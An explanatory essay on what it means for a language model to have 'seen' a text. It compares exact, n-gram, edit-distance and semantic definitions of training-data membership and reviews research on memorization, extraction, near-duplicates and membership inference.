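# What it should mean for a model to have seen a piece of data

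## What are people asking when they ask whether a model has seen a text?

When people ask whether an AI model "has seen" a text, they are asking about training-data membership, which means whether the text was part of the data used to train the model. The question arises mostly for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them on trillions of words, much of it from the public web, and most developers do not publish the data. A novelist who wants to know whether a model has seen her book therefore usually can't look it up. Even with full access to the data, she would have to say which texts she meant, because the web also holds excerpts, scanned copies with errors, translations and plot summaries of the book.

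### How training works

A developer first gathers text. The training corpus is everything the developer then trains the model on, at every stage. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens as input and gives the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

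Training repeats one step a huge number of times. The training program feeds in a stretch of the corpus, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. Any trace the text leaves is in the parameters, mixed with the traces of everything else in the corpus, and no step stores the text as a document.

The quantity that these adjustments push down is the loss. For a text of T tokens it is an average:

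loss = −(1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of one half adds 0.69 nats to the sum, and one with a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Loss is often described as the model's surprise at a text. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, describes it as how hard the text is to predict, which should be lower for a sentence from the corpus than for a comparable sentence from elsewhere. Low loss is therefore a reason to suspect that a text was in the corpus, but a weak one by itself, because clichés and legal boilerplate are easy to predict whether or not they were in it.

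A text can enter a model's training at any of several stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, including their training data, and illustrates the usual order of these stages. Pretraining uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens that strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a third stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens prepares the model for long documents. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program rewards the good ones.

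Even complete records need careful reading, because a text can be in the pool of source data and never reach the model. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish their 9-trillion-token pool of cleaned pretraining text from the mix of about 6 trillion tokens they drew from it for training, with some texts repeated. Developers can also feed in a text but leave part of it out of the loss. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the open model of the same name, from Swiss public institutions, was trained. One stage included example conversations but computed the loss only on the assistant's words, so the model received the user's words as input but was not trained to predict them.

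### Three questions behind one word

People who ask whether a model has seen a text may be asking whether the text was in the training corpus, whether training on it changed the model, or whether someone can extract it from the model. The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to the next is no.

A text can be in the corpus and have almost no effect on the finished model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a small model from scratch and planted benchmark questions with their correct answers in its data. The finished model gained about one percentage point on questions planted four times and 19 points on those planted 144 times. Much of what the model learned from the planted questions faded as it trained on other text.

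A model can also get better at predicting a text it wasn't trained on. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last 50-billion-token stage of base training for OLMo 2 1B, a small predecessor of Olmo 3. They matched documents in pairs, inserted one of each pair at random, and compared the result with the official run, which included neither. The scientific papers they left out still became easier for the model to predict, by 0.042 nats per token on average, most likely because the rerun included many similar papers. Inserting a paper added a further 0.023 nats per token. A shift in the model's predictions is therefore poor evidence about whether it saw a particular paper, unless the investigator can compare that paper with similar ones known to be absent. The difference a piece of training data makes, measured by comparing models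 trained with and without it, is called counterfactual influence.

A model changed by training on a text will not necessarily reproduce it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) studied models trained on text free of duplicates. In some settings, a test based on loss separated training texts from fresh ones with a score of 0.97, while attempts to extract the training texts from the model had a success rate of zero.

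A model can also produce a text word for word when its training corpus contains no exact copy. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token sequences that a model completed exactly when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of them exactly. For each of these completed sequences that they traced, they found near-duplicates in the corpus that differed from the original by small edits. When Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated work from the same paper, their model completed 74.4% of the sequences word for word, though its corpus contained none of them verbatim.

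Three terms are relevant to this last question. A completion is the model's continuation of a given opening. It isn't evidence of what the corpus contains, since a model given "Part I, Part II, Part III" will continue with "Part IV" whatever its training data. Memorization means that the model has encoded a specific training text. The sign of this is an unusually high probability for that text. Extraction means prompting a model to output a text it has memorized.

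In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how large the gap between memorization and extraction can be. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to compute the probabilities of passages from *The Da Vinci Code*, with a recent book by the same author that the model could not have been trained on as the baseline. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel had probabilities above that baseline, which the researchers count as memorization. But with 100,000 attempts, only passages covering 12.3% of the novel could be reliably reproduced word for word. Reproducing a single passage with a probability at the baseline would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts.

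Some developers try to keep a text in training while preventing its extraction. Xu and colleagues use a method called the Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens of each text as prediction targets, so that the model is never trained to predict the whole passage. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the previous version, describes how near-duplicates defeat this method. A shift of one token changes which tokens are skipped, so the model can learn the tokens skipped in one copy from another.

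### Definitions and tests

A membership definition is a rule for deciding whether a text is a member or a non-member of the training corpus, supposing that someone could inspect the whole corpus. Searching the corpus for a sentence is one way to apply such a rule. A membership test, usually called membership inference in the technical literature, is a procedure for guessing membership from the model's behaviour, without the corpus. For example, a tester might give the model half the sentence and see whether it produces the rest.

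Many definitions rely on n-grams, runs of n consecutive tokens that two texts share, while others are broader. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) illustrates the difficulty: if the corpus contains "Harry Potter drew his wand", is "The wand was drawn by Harry Potter" also a member? The answer depends on a decision about what should count, which a better test or a closer reading of the corpus can't settle.

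Tests make mistakes under any definition. Banaei and colleagues gave one test a twin of the model, trained without the documents they had inserted. Even with this help, the test caught only 3.8% of the documents inserted once, at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flagged one non-member in a hundred. A negative result from such a test is therefore little evidence that a document was absent from the corpus.

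The two are also hard to separate, because scoring a test requires first labelling texts as members and non-members. Researchers disagree about what the 40% result above implies for this labelling. Liu and colleagues take it as evidence against definitions based on shared n-grams, because these miss texts that the model can plainly produce. Cooper and colleagues answer that near-duplicates are members for practical purposes, since the model was trained on their content. They therefore argue that the surviving completions do not discredit extraction as evidence of training.

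### Text in the prompt

A model can also repeat a text from its prompt. Users paste documents there, and a chatbot with web search adds the pages it fetches before it answers. Apertus 1.5 can take in 262,144 tokens this way, roughly the length of a long novel. None of this changes the model's parameters.

Text in the prompt can still have a large effect on the output. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models to judge false claims about invented people. Without supporting material, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. With a single news report in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93%. A model can also repeat text from its prompt verbatim, whether or not it was trained on that text. Cooper and colleagues told a version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages supplied in the prompt, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere,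 and it reproduced both kinds at the same rate. Anyone testing whether a chatbot was trained on a text therefore has to keep the text out of the prompt and turn search off.

### How much text is "a text"?

We can't say whether a model has seen a text until we specify the unit, such as a sentence, a paragraph or a whole work. Nik Khah searched two public training corpora for passages from six famous novels, all certainly present in many copies. One sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* turned up about a hundred times in the first corpus and about ten times in the second. A search for a 140-word paragraph typically found nothing, because the copies differ in punctuation and line breaks, and an exact match fails at the first difference. Exact matching therefore counts the sentence as present but not the paragraph around it. Whether the novel counts as present also depends on how much of it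 has to be there.

Researchers have chosen very different units. *EL-MIA* (2025) traces a progression from fixed-length token sequences (256 tokens, in one well-known case) to whole documents and datasets, and itself tests for sensitive entities mentioned in the data. The choice affects what a test can detect. Banaei and colleagues could rarely identify a single inserted document, but with 13 matched pairs they could detect training on a collection four times out of five. Liu and colleagues suggest that a unit could also be a group of similar sequences, so that the article and its reprints would be counted together as seen or unseen. On the policy side, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls membership "an inherently fuzzy concept" and lists the right level of detail for reporting it among the open problems.

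### One article, five situations

In *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) imagines a newspaper writer who gives a model the first half of his article, gets the second half back word for word, and goes to court. The developer hands over ten trillion tokens of training data, and the writer has to decide what to search for.

Suppose that the article is an 800-word report in a regional newspaper on why a town's flood wall failed. Its relation to a model could take any of these forms:

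- **(a)** The article itself is in the training corpus, once.
- **(b)** The corpus contains only a syndicated copy, in which another newspaper's editors changed some sentences.
- **(c)** The corpus contains only another outlet's paraphrase, with the same facts in different words.
- **(d)** The article is in the corpus in many copies.
- **(e)** The corpus contains nothing like it, and the model reads the article through web search when a user asks about the flood wall.

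Situation (b) is common in journalism. Wire services distribute stories to many newspapers, and local editors shorten them to fit the page (*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, 2022). *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) cites two copies of a story that differ only in the opening, where one has "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other "(AP)". In a sample of 200,000 English news articles, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, which they consider a lower bound.

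The same researchers show why (c) should be treated separately. Their detector, which compares wording, linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the versions that a language model had rewritten while keeping every fact, name and number.

Situation (d) often comes from how developers collect web text. Crawlers visit the same page repeatedly, and some widely used corpora remove duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of state-media articles from one such corpus. Keeping only the latest version of the article at each web address cut the collection's English part from 79 million articles to 21 million.

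Cases like these affect four kinds of decision. An auditor checks whether unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on chosen data, has really removed the flood-wall article. A researcher who doubts a benchmark score asks whether the test questions, or something close to them, were in the corpus. A court in a copyright dispute asks whether the developer used the newspaper's work. A legislator writing disclosure rules decides what the developer must tell the public about the data.

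## When does matching text make something training data?

Someone who can search a training corpus for a text must still decide what counts as a match. Researchers and developers have used rules that range from requiring an identical copy of the whole document to accepting a shared phrase of a few words, so the same text can be a member of the corpus under one rule but not another.

### From an identical record to a shared phrase

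The strictest rule counts a text as a member only if the corpus contains the same document, character for character. Applying it takes little computation, because a program can reduce each document to a short code, called a hash, and compare the codes. But under this rule, even a corrected typo or a new headline makes a different document. The flood-wall article is therefore a member in situation (a), where the corpus contains the article itself, but not in situation (b), where the corpus contains only the syndicated copy with some changed sentences.

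Most rules in use compare n-grams instead. Liu and colleagues state a general version: a text x is a member of a dataset D if x shares at least one n-gram with any text in D. In symbols:

n-grams(x) ∩ n-grams(D) ≠ ∅

Whether x counts as a member then depends on n. If n is the full length of x, the only n-gram is x itself, so the rule requires an exact copy. If n is 1, a single shared word is enough. Lowering n can only add members, since two texts that share a run of 13 tokens also share a run of 12. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose a generous rule. Other approximate rules typically require many shared n-grams, so a text that fails to match under this rule would also fail under those at the same n.

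The rule ignores the length of x, so one shared run makes the whole text a member. Suzanne Collins published the novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* after the training data cutoff for Meta's Llama 3.1, but Cooper and colleagues point out that the novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". If n is 13, a couple of lines of Poe are enough to make the novel a member of that training data.

Cooper and colleagues define membership by the closeness of whole passages. Their definition requires three choices: a passage length, a measure d of how different two passages of that length are, and a tolerance ε. A passage s is a member if the corpus contains any passage y of the same length for which

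d(y, s) ≤ ε

They call the set of all passages within the tolerance a ball around s. With a tolerance of zero, the ball contains only s and the rule again requires an exact copy. A common choice for d is edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions or replacements that turns one passage into the other. The definition does not set the tolerance. In their work on *The Da Vinci Code*, they allowed five edits in a passage of 50 tokens, which raised the extractable share of the novel from 12.3% to 18.7%.

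### Both rules applied to one sentence

Suppose that the newspaper's report contains this sentence:

> The flood wall failed because engineers had ignored the cracks for years.

The sentence has 12 words. For simplicity, we count each word as one token and ignore capitals and punctuation. Suppose the corpus contains one of the three 12-word texts below and nothing else that resembles the sentence.

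| Text in the corpus | Longest shared run | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Edited:** The flood wall failed because inspectors had ignored the damage for years | 5 words | 2 |
| **Reordered:** Because engineers had ignored the cracks for years, the flood wall failed | 8 words | 8 |
| **Different story:** The flood wall failed because a barge struck it during the storm | 5 words | 7 |

The edited copy replaces two words, so the runs it shares with the original sentence are five, three and two words long. Under the n-gram rule, the original is therefore a member only when n is 5 or less. Under the tolerance rule, it is a member only when the tolerance is 2 or more.

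The barge sentence gives a different cause for the failure but opens with the same five words. No value of n accepts the edited copy and rejects the barge sentence, but any tolerance from 2 to 6 does.

The n-gram rule does better on the reordered copy, which keeps a run of eight words. The copy's edit distance is large because moving a clause means deleting four words at one end and inserting them at the other. Any tolerance wide enough to match it also matches the barge sentence. In a longer article the edit-distance search would do better, since a 12-word window that started four words before "because" would be at most four edits away. Neither rule takes account of meaning. Replacing "ignored" with "reported" takes a single edit and reverses the accusation.

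Edit distance is therefore not simply a looser rule than n-gram overlap, but the two are related. One edit can spoil at most n of a passage's n-grams, since no more than n runs of that length contain any given token. A passage of T tokens has T − n + 1 n-grams, so at least one of them survives k edits whenever

T − n + 1 > k × n

Geneticists rely on the same relation when they compare fragments of DNA. *Estimating Sequence Similarity from Read Sets for Clustering Next-Generation Sequencing data* (2017) uses counts of short strings as a fast substitute for edit distance. For a passage of 50 tokens and five edits, the inequality holds for n up to 8, so every passage within Cooper and colleagues' five-edit tolerance also matches under an 8-gram rule. A passage that matches under the 8-gram rule can still fall outside that tolerance, because two passages that share eight tokens can differ in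 the other 42.

### The rules developers have used

Developers have mostly used overlap rules to check whether benchmark questions were in their training data. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI later used a shared string of 50 characters for GPT-4, and that Meta used runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. These lengths are in different units, but Cooper and colleagues equate 50 tokens with about 37 English words, so eight tokens is about six words, less than half the length used for GPT-3.

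Such details change which copies of the flood-wall sentence count as matches. The sentence has 12 words, so a rule that requires a run of 13 matching words can't match it even to an identical copy. An eight-word rule matches the reordered copy but not the edited one. A 50-character rule matches the reordered copy only if spaces count, because the eight shared words come to 50 characters with spaces and 43 without.

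Researchers who need texts that a model has certainly not seen must also decide how long an overlap has to be to count as a match. Before their insertion experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of the data behind OLMo 2 for verbatim overlaps of 40 words or more with the documents they planned to insert. They replaced 156 documents with such overlaps, and they acknowledge that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. Forty words is a lenient standard for calling a document unseen, but a much lower threshold would have left them with few documents to use.

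### Short runs turn unseen text into members

The evidence for that comes from *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), which used the Pile, a public training corpus of about 800 gigabytes. The Pile's makers had set aside a test portion and removed documents from it that duplicated training documents, and Duan and colleagues removed further duplicates. They then took samples of up to 200 words from the test portion and measured what share of each sample's 7-grams occurred anywhere in the training portion.

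On average, 32.5% of the seven-word runs in a held-out Wikipedia sample from the Pile also occur in the training text. The average was 39.3% for scientific preprints, 41.0% for biomedical papers, 62.3% for court opinions, 72.8% for mathematics exercises and 76.9% for computer code from GitHub. A sample of 200 words contains 194 runs of seven words, so at Wikipedia's average, about 63 of them also occur in the training text. If sharing one seven-word run with the training text is enough for a sample to count as seen, then nearly all of the Pile's held-out text would count as seen.

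Text written after the training data was collected also overlaps with it. Duan and colleagues took Wikipedia articles created in August 2023 or later, more than three years after the Pile's copy of Wikipedia, and found an average overlap of 13.9%, or about 27 shared runs in a 200-word sample. (For held-out articles from the original period, their paper gives 39.3% in this comparison and 32.5% elsewhere.) The overlap comes from stock phrases, quotations and the standard wording of a field, and each matching run may come from a different training document.

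The same overlap makes it harder to judge membership tests. Duan and colleagues ran five such tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters. The usual score, AUC, is the chance that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. No test exceeded 0.6 on any kind of text except GitHub code. Duan and colleagues then replaced the non-members with samples that had at most 20% of their 7-grams in the training text. For the largest model, the plain loss test's score on Wikipedia rose from 0.516 to 0.666. One of the other tests rose from 0.512 to 0.792 on biomedical papers, and another from 0.690 to 0.908 on code.

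Non-members chosen for low overlap are unusual texts, so a test can pick them out without detecting membership at all. Duan and colleagues make this point and advise against changing benchmarks to use such texts. Nik Khah found a similar effect in 2026. Replacing the non-members with sentences in a different register raised one detector's AUC from 0.83 to 0.94.

Duan and colleagues offer two explanations for the near-random scores. One is that the boundary between members and non-members is blurred, and the other is that a text leaves little imprint when a model trains on it about once among billions of others. Nik Khah's results support the second explanation. That study used an index to count exactly how often each sentence occurs in the corpora of two model families, so it didn't have to guess which sentences were members. At the levels of repetition found in ordinary text, the correlation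 between a sentence's count and how hard it was for the model to predict was only about −0.08, where −1 would be a perfect relation. A sharper definition of membership would make it clear which texts count as members, but these tests would probably remain weak.

### Long runs let copies escape

A large n avoids most accidental matches but misses copies with small changes. If an editor changes one word in each sentence, no shared run will be much longer than a sentence or two. Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment, in which 40% of completions survived, shows that such copies can still enable a model to complete the text.

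They trained four models from scratch, with roughly 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on the same 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then tested the models on the first 50 tokens of every training document. Given the first 25 tokens, the smallest model produced the next 25 exactly for 76,648 passages, and the largest did so for 175,813.

Next they deleted the completed passages from the corpus. A program moved a 50-token window along the text and removed the window if it shared an n-gram with any passage on the list. They did this separately for n = 50, 20, 10 and 5, where n = 50 removes only exact copies. They then trained a new model on each reduced corpus and repeated the test. The table gives the results for the model with 1.6 billion parameters. Its last column, which follows from the inequality above, shows how many edits a copy of a listed passage could contain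 and still be certain to have been deleted.

| Length of shared run that triggered deletion | Share of corpus deleted | Passages the new model still completed | No copies left within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copy) | 0.05% | 40.1% | 0 edits |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% | 1 edit |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% | 4 edits |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% | 9 edits |

The percentages were nearly the same for the largest model and somewhat higher for the smallest (48% after exact deletion). Results were also similar for passages of 100 tokens (43% after exact deletion). The researchers did the exact deletion run five times in all. Each of the five models completed between 39.6% and 43.6% of the passages, but only about 23% of the passages were completed by all five. This suggests that which passages a model completes depends partly on chance, while how many it completes depends mainly on the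 corpus.

After exact deletion, the survivors included meaningful prose, such as a standard description of dyslexia and the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, along with boilerplate from genealogy websites. After the stricter 5-gram deletion, almost all the survivors were patterns that a reader could continue without having seen them, such as the alphabet, the ten times table, and an alphabetical list of state abbreviations.

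Liu and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of only six survivors, chosen at random, two for each of the three longer run lengths. They found passages fewer than 20 edits away for all six. One near-duplicate of the Sixth Amendment passage differed from it in little more than a missing comma and a lowercase "s" in "State", so a rule that removed only exact copies did not remove it.

No setting in the table does well at both removing the listed passages and keeping the rest of the corpus. Exact deletion removes almost nothing from the corpus but leaves two in five of the passages. The 5-gram rule removes nearly all of them, but it also removes almost a third of the training data, most of it text that merely shares a common phrase with something on the list. The 10-gram rule looks like a fair compromise for these passages, but it may not be for another corpus or for a listed text that people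 quote and adapt more freely.

### Does the definition ignore how the data were made?

Liu and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from a second result. They built training data that shared no n-gram with a chosen recent text, and models fine-tuned on these data could then complete the text, sometimes word for word.

They think a better measure of similarity would not fix the definition, because it is based only on the finished dataset and leaves out the information that went into making it. Whoever made those training data had the text and worked from it, and an n-gram search can't detect that.

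This diagnosis fits the second result well but the first poorly. In the deletion experiment, the remaining pages were ordinary reprints and templates that nobody had constructed with the deleted passages in mind, and a shorter n removed most of their effect. Liu and colleagues also report that they could not produce the second effect with naturally occurring data. For an honest developer using ordinary web text, most of the problem comes from the choice of similarity measure. The information used to construct the dataset matters when someone has a motive to hide a text, such as a developer who wants both a high benchmark score and a clean overlap report.

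The idea would also be hard to apply as a definition. An auditor would need records of how each part of the data was produced, which the corpus doesn't contain. The definition would also be very broad. If anything made with knowledge of a text counts as that text, then translations, reviews and student plot summaries of a novel all count as the novel. To exclude some of them, the definition would have to state how much of the original must carry over, which is again a measure of similarity. The researchers make a more modest practical recommendation, that developers who publish overlap statistics also report measures other than n-gram overlap.

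### How much of the disagreement is about words?

Cooper and colleagues object that the deleted passages are still members of the training data because near-duplicates remain in the corpus. This objection follows from their tolerance rule. On this view, a model that recites the Sixth Amendment after training on slightly different copies has memorized it in the ordinary sense.

The two groups nearly agree on the facts. Liu and colleagues themselves describe survivors as de facto members under a different definition, or as too simple to prove anything. They also propose grouping similar sequences into one unit, which is roughly what a ball does. They use "non-member" for the 40% to mean that the corpus contains no identical run of 50 tokens, while Cooper and colleagues use it to mean that the corpus contains nothing within the tolerance. Both statements can be true of the same passage, and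 to that extent the two groups disagree only about what the word means.

However, the objection doesn't cover every surviving completion. After the 5-gram deletion, the corpus contained no copy within nine edits of a listed passage, so the remaining 1% are non-members even under Cooper and colleagues' five-edit tolerance. Predictability can explain those completions, since any competent model can continue the ten times table. To account for such cases, Cooper and colleagues compare a passage's probability with that of similar unseen passages before calling it memorized.

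The cases in between are harder to classify. Liu and colleagues searched for neighbours up to 19 edits away in passages of 50 tokens, almost four times the tolerance that Cooper and colleagues used. Some of these neighbours were different texts built on the same template. One surviving passage gave the land and water area of Raymond, Mississippi, and one of its neighbours gave the figures for a place in Maine. That is a near-duplicate only in a loose sense, and neither group counted how many surviving passages have a copy within five edits. The objection is convincing for quotations and reprints, but we don't know how much of the 40% it applies to.

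No definition can settle whether an exact text leaves a trace of its own when near-duplicates are present. An early result from Duan and colleagues suggested that models treat even lightly edited copies as new. They replaced between 1 and 25 tokens of training texts with random ones. The loss test flagged none of the altered texts as members, even at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary non-members. But a random token in the middle of a sentence raises the loss for any model, and real editors don't make such changes. With similar-meaning replacements for 5% of the tokens, the tests flagged between 2.3% and 8.2% of the altered texts at the same threshold.

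Natural copies gave the opposite result. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group that ran the deletion experiment) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters many times on news articles, with and without particular articles and their near-duplicates. They set a membership test to flag 1% of absent articles when no near-duplicates were present. When near-duplicates were present, the test flagged 99.7% of absent articles. In a second experiment, on Wikipedia passages and a smaller model, they gave the test the information that near-duplicates were present, and it then detected almost perfectly whether the exact passage was also present.

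So the exact text did leave its own trace, at least after fine-tuning, where each text influences the model far more than in pretraining. Auditors can use that trace only if they know which near-duplicates the corpus contains, and outsiders seldom do. Cooper and colleagues are right that a well-supported extraction shows training on the text or on something very close to it, but it doesn't show which copy the developer had. In situation (b), the newspaper therefore has good evidence that the model learned its sentences, but none that the developer downloaded its page.

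## Does rewritten or second-hand text count?

In situation (c), the corpus contains only another outlet's paraphrase of the flood-wall article. Rules based on n-grams or edit distance will usually miss the paraphrase because they compare wording. To count the model as having seen the article, we need a definition based on content, one that includes semantic duplicates, which are texts with the same content or task in different words.

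A model can also be indirectly exposed to an article through another model. If a developer trains it on text written by a second model that learned from the article, then the article affected the training data, although nobody put it into the corpus.

### Defining sameness of content

The cheapest definition to apply uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

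cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0. A text is a member if its similarity to at least one text in the corpus is above a chosen threshold.

But texts can be close merely because they share a topic. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems. When they compared programming problems with training texts, only 60% to 85% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates. Most of the close matches for a benchmark of logic puzzles were far easier puzzles of the same type. An embedding model would probably also place our flood-wall sentence very near the version in which the engineers had "reported" the cracks.

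Another definition relies on a judge, human or machine, who reads both texts and decides whether they say the same thing. Spiesberger and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and compared its verdicts with 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The model accepted at least 96% of the pairs they considered exact or equivalent, and at most 5.5% of those they considered different. It did worse when one task was only part of the other, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 16.5% for MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. The verdict on these partial matches depends on the judge's instructions.

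The instructions in this case were based on a functional definition, under which a training text is a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list of lists into a single list. The corpus contained a function that did this by a different method and with different variable names, and the researchers counted it as a duplicate.

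Unlike the cosine, the functional rule can hold in one direction and fail in the other. Someone who can flatten lists nested to any depth can flatten a list with one level of nesting, but someone who can flatten one level may not be able to flatten more. The rule also depends on the learner, since a hint that suffices for a strong model may be useless to a weak one. It suits tasks better than prose, because a news report has no solution. For prose we would have to adapt the rule, perhaps by asking whether someone who learned the paraphrase could answer every question that can be answered from the original. A paraphrase that keeps all the facts would meet that standard, but a two-line summary would not.

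### Where does the content end?

None of these definitions has a natural boundary. Suppose an editor cuts the flood-wall report to its main facts. A columnist uses the short version as the opening example in a piece on ageing flood defences. Another writer expands the column's remarks on concrete and drops the example, and a teacher turns the result into a worksheet on why concrete cracks. Each text is close to the one before it, but the worksheet has nothing to do with the town or its flood.

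The same thing can happen with embeddings. If each rewrite turns the vector by 15 degrees, neighbouring versions have a similarity of 0.97. After six such turns in the same direction, the first and last versions have a similarity of 0.

Sameness therefore has to be measured from a fixed target, as in Cooper and colleagues' tolerance rule. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) also defines near-duplicates by their distance from a target text. This method compares every version in the chain with the original report, and the later ones differ too much to count as the same. A program that instead links each text to its neighbours could put the report and the worksheet in one group. Liu and colleagues' proposal to treat a group of similar sequences as a single unit needs a fixed centre for the same reason. Even with a fixed target, someone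 has to choose the tolerance.

The answer also depends on which features of the target matter. Two reporters at the same press conference will report the same facts without having read each other's work. A judge who compares only content would call their reports semantic duplicates, but if the corpus contains only one, it seems wrong to say that the model has seen the other. Common programming tasks raise the same problem. Spiesberger and colleagues found a semantic duplicate of every MBPP exercise in the corpus they studied, and many of these are probably just functions that programmers often need.

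Ideas and style spread even further. The report's main idea, that neglect causes disasters, appears in many other texts, and so do openings that quote a resident. A usable content definition therefore has to list the details that must carry over, such as names, dates, figures and the sequence of events. If the question concerns one author's work, the definition must also require that the text in the corpus derives from the target, which similarity alone can't establish.

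### What rewrites do to a model

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much altered copies of a text contribute to a model's memorizing it. They used a language model to generate passages of 100 tokens, then flipped a coin for each passage to decide whether to add it and several altered copies to the training data or leave them all out. They then continued training four existing models, with roughly one to three billion parameters, and recorded how well a membership test separated the included passages from the others.

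To interpret the scores, they repeated the training with exact copies instead of altered ones and calculated how many exact copies produced the same score. This gives the exact duplicate equivalent, ρ. An altered copy with a ρ of 0.5 adds half as much to memorization as an exact copy.

| Change to the 100-token passage | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
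| 1 random token inserted between runs of 20 | 0.83 |
| 10 random tokens inserted between runs of 20 | 0.70 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | about 0.53 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The first two rows give ranges across different models, and the other rows are for GPT-Neo 1.3B only. Two copies, each with a tenth of its tokens replaced, add more than a single exact copy does. This is called mosaic memory, because the model assembles a passage from fragments in different texts.

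Such copies are common. In SlimPajama, a public corpus whose makers had already removed near-identical documents, passages that occurred 1,000 times verbatim had about 4,000 more copies that differed by at most 14 edits. Many of these are probably templated text, such as the Wikipedia articles on French communes.

The effect depends mainly on wording. When Shilov and colleagues replaced ten tokens with words that fitted the context, ρ was 0.65, compared with 0.54 for random words. Replacing five more tokens with fitting words lowered ρ to 0.52, so a few changed words mattered more than whether the passage still made sense. Even passages with 15 random replacements had a ρ of 0.43, higher than any paraphrase. Among the paraphrases, ρ was lower when less of the original wording remained. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared an average of 29 four-token runs with the original, and Llama's shared about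 8.

These figures are limited evidence about content because the membership test scored the original wording. It could not detect a model that had learned a passage's content but not its wording. The result can be quite different for skills. On one reasoning benchmark, Spiesberger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raised accuracy about as much as fine-tuning on exact copies. Shilov and colleagues also included an unaltered copy with every set of altered ones, so their figures show how much rewrites reinforce a text that is present, which may differ from the effect of rewrites alone. They add that larger models, trained from scratch, might memorize more by meaning.

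A paraphrase of the flood-wall article in the corpus adds fairly little to the risk that a model will recite the article, and a definition that treats the paraphrase as equal to a copy exaggerates that risk. The paraphrase may matter as much as the article, though, to someone asking whether the model could have learned the facts from its training data.

### Text that arrives through another model

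Some developers have a model rewrite web pages and then train on the rewrites. This is large-scale paraphrasing, and the GPT-4o result gives a rough idea of how much of the original wording can survive it. An n-gram rule may or may not count the source page as a member, depending on how closely the rewrite follows its wording. A content rule counts the page as long as the rewrite keeps its facts. The developer, at least, can easily check the condition about origin, because it chose the pages and fed them to the rewriting model.

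In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The two common forms are soft distillation, in which the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to possible next tokens, and hard distillation, in which the student trains on text the teacher has written. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) argues that if a teacher can recite its training data, any student trained on its outputs is exposed to those data. Measurements are needed to determine how much of the data reaches the student.

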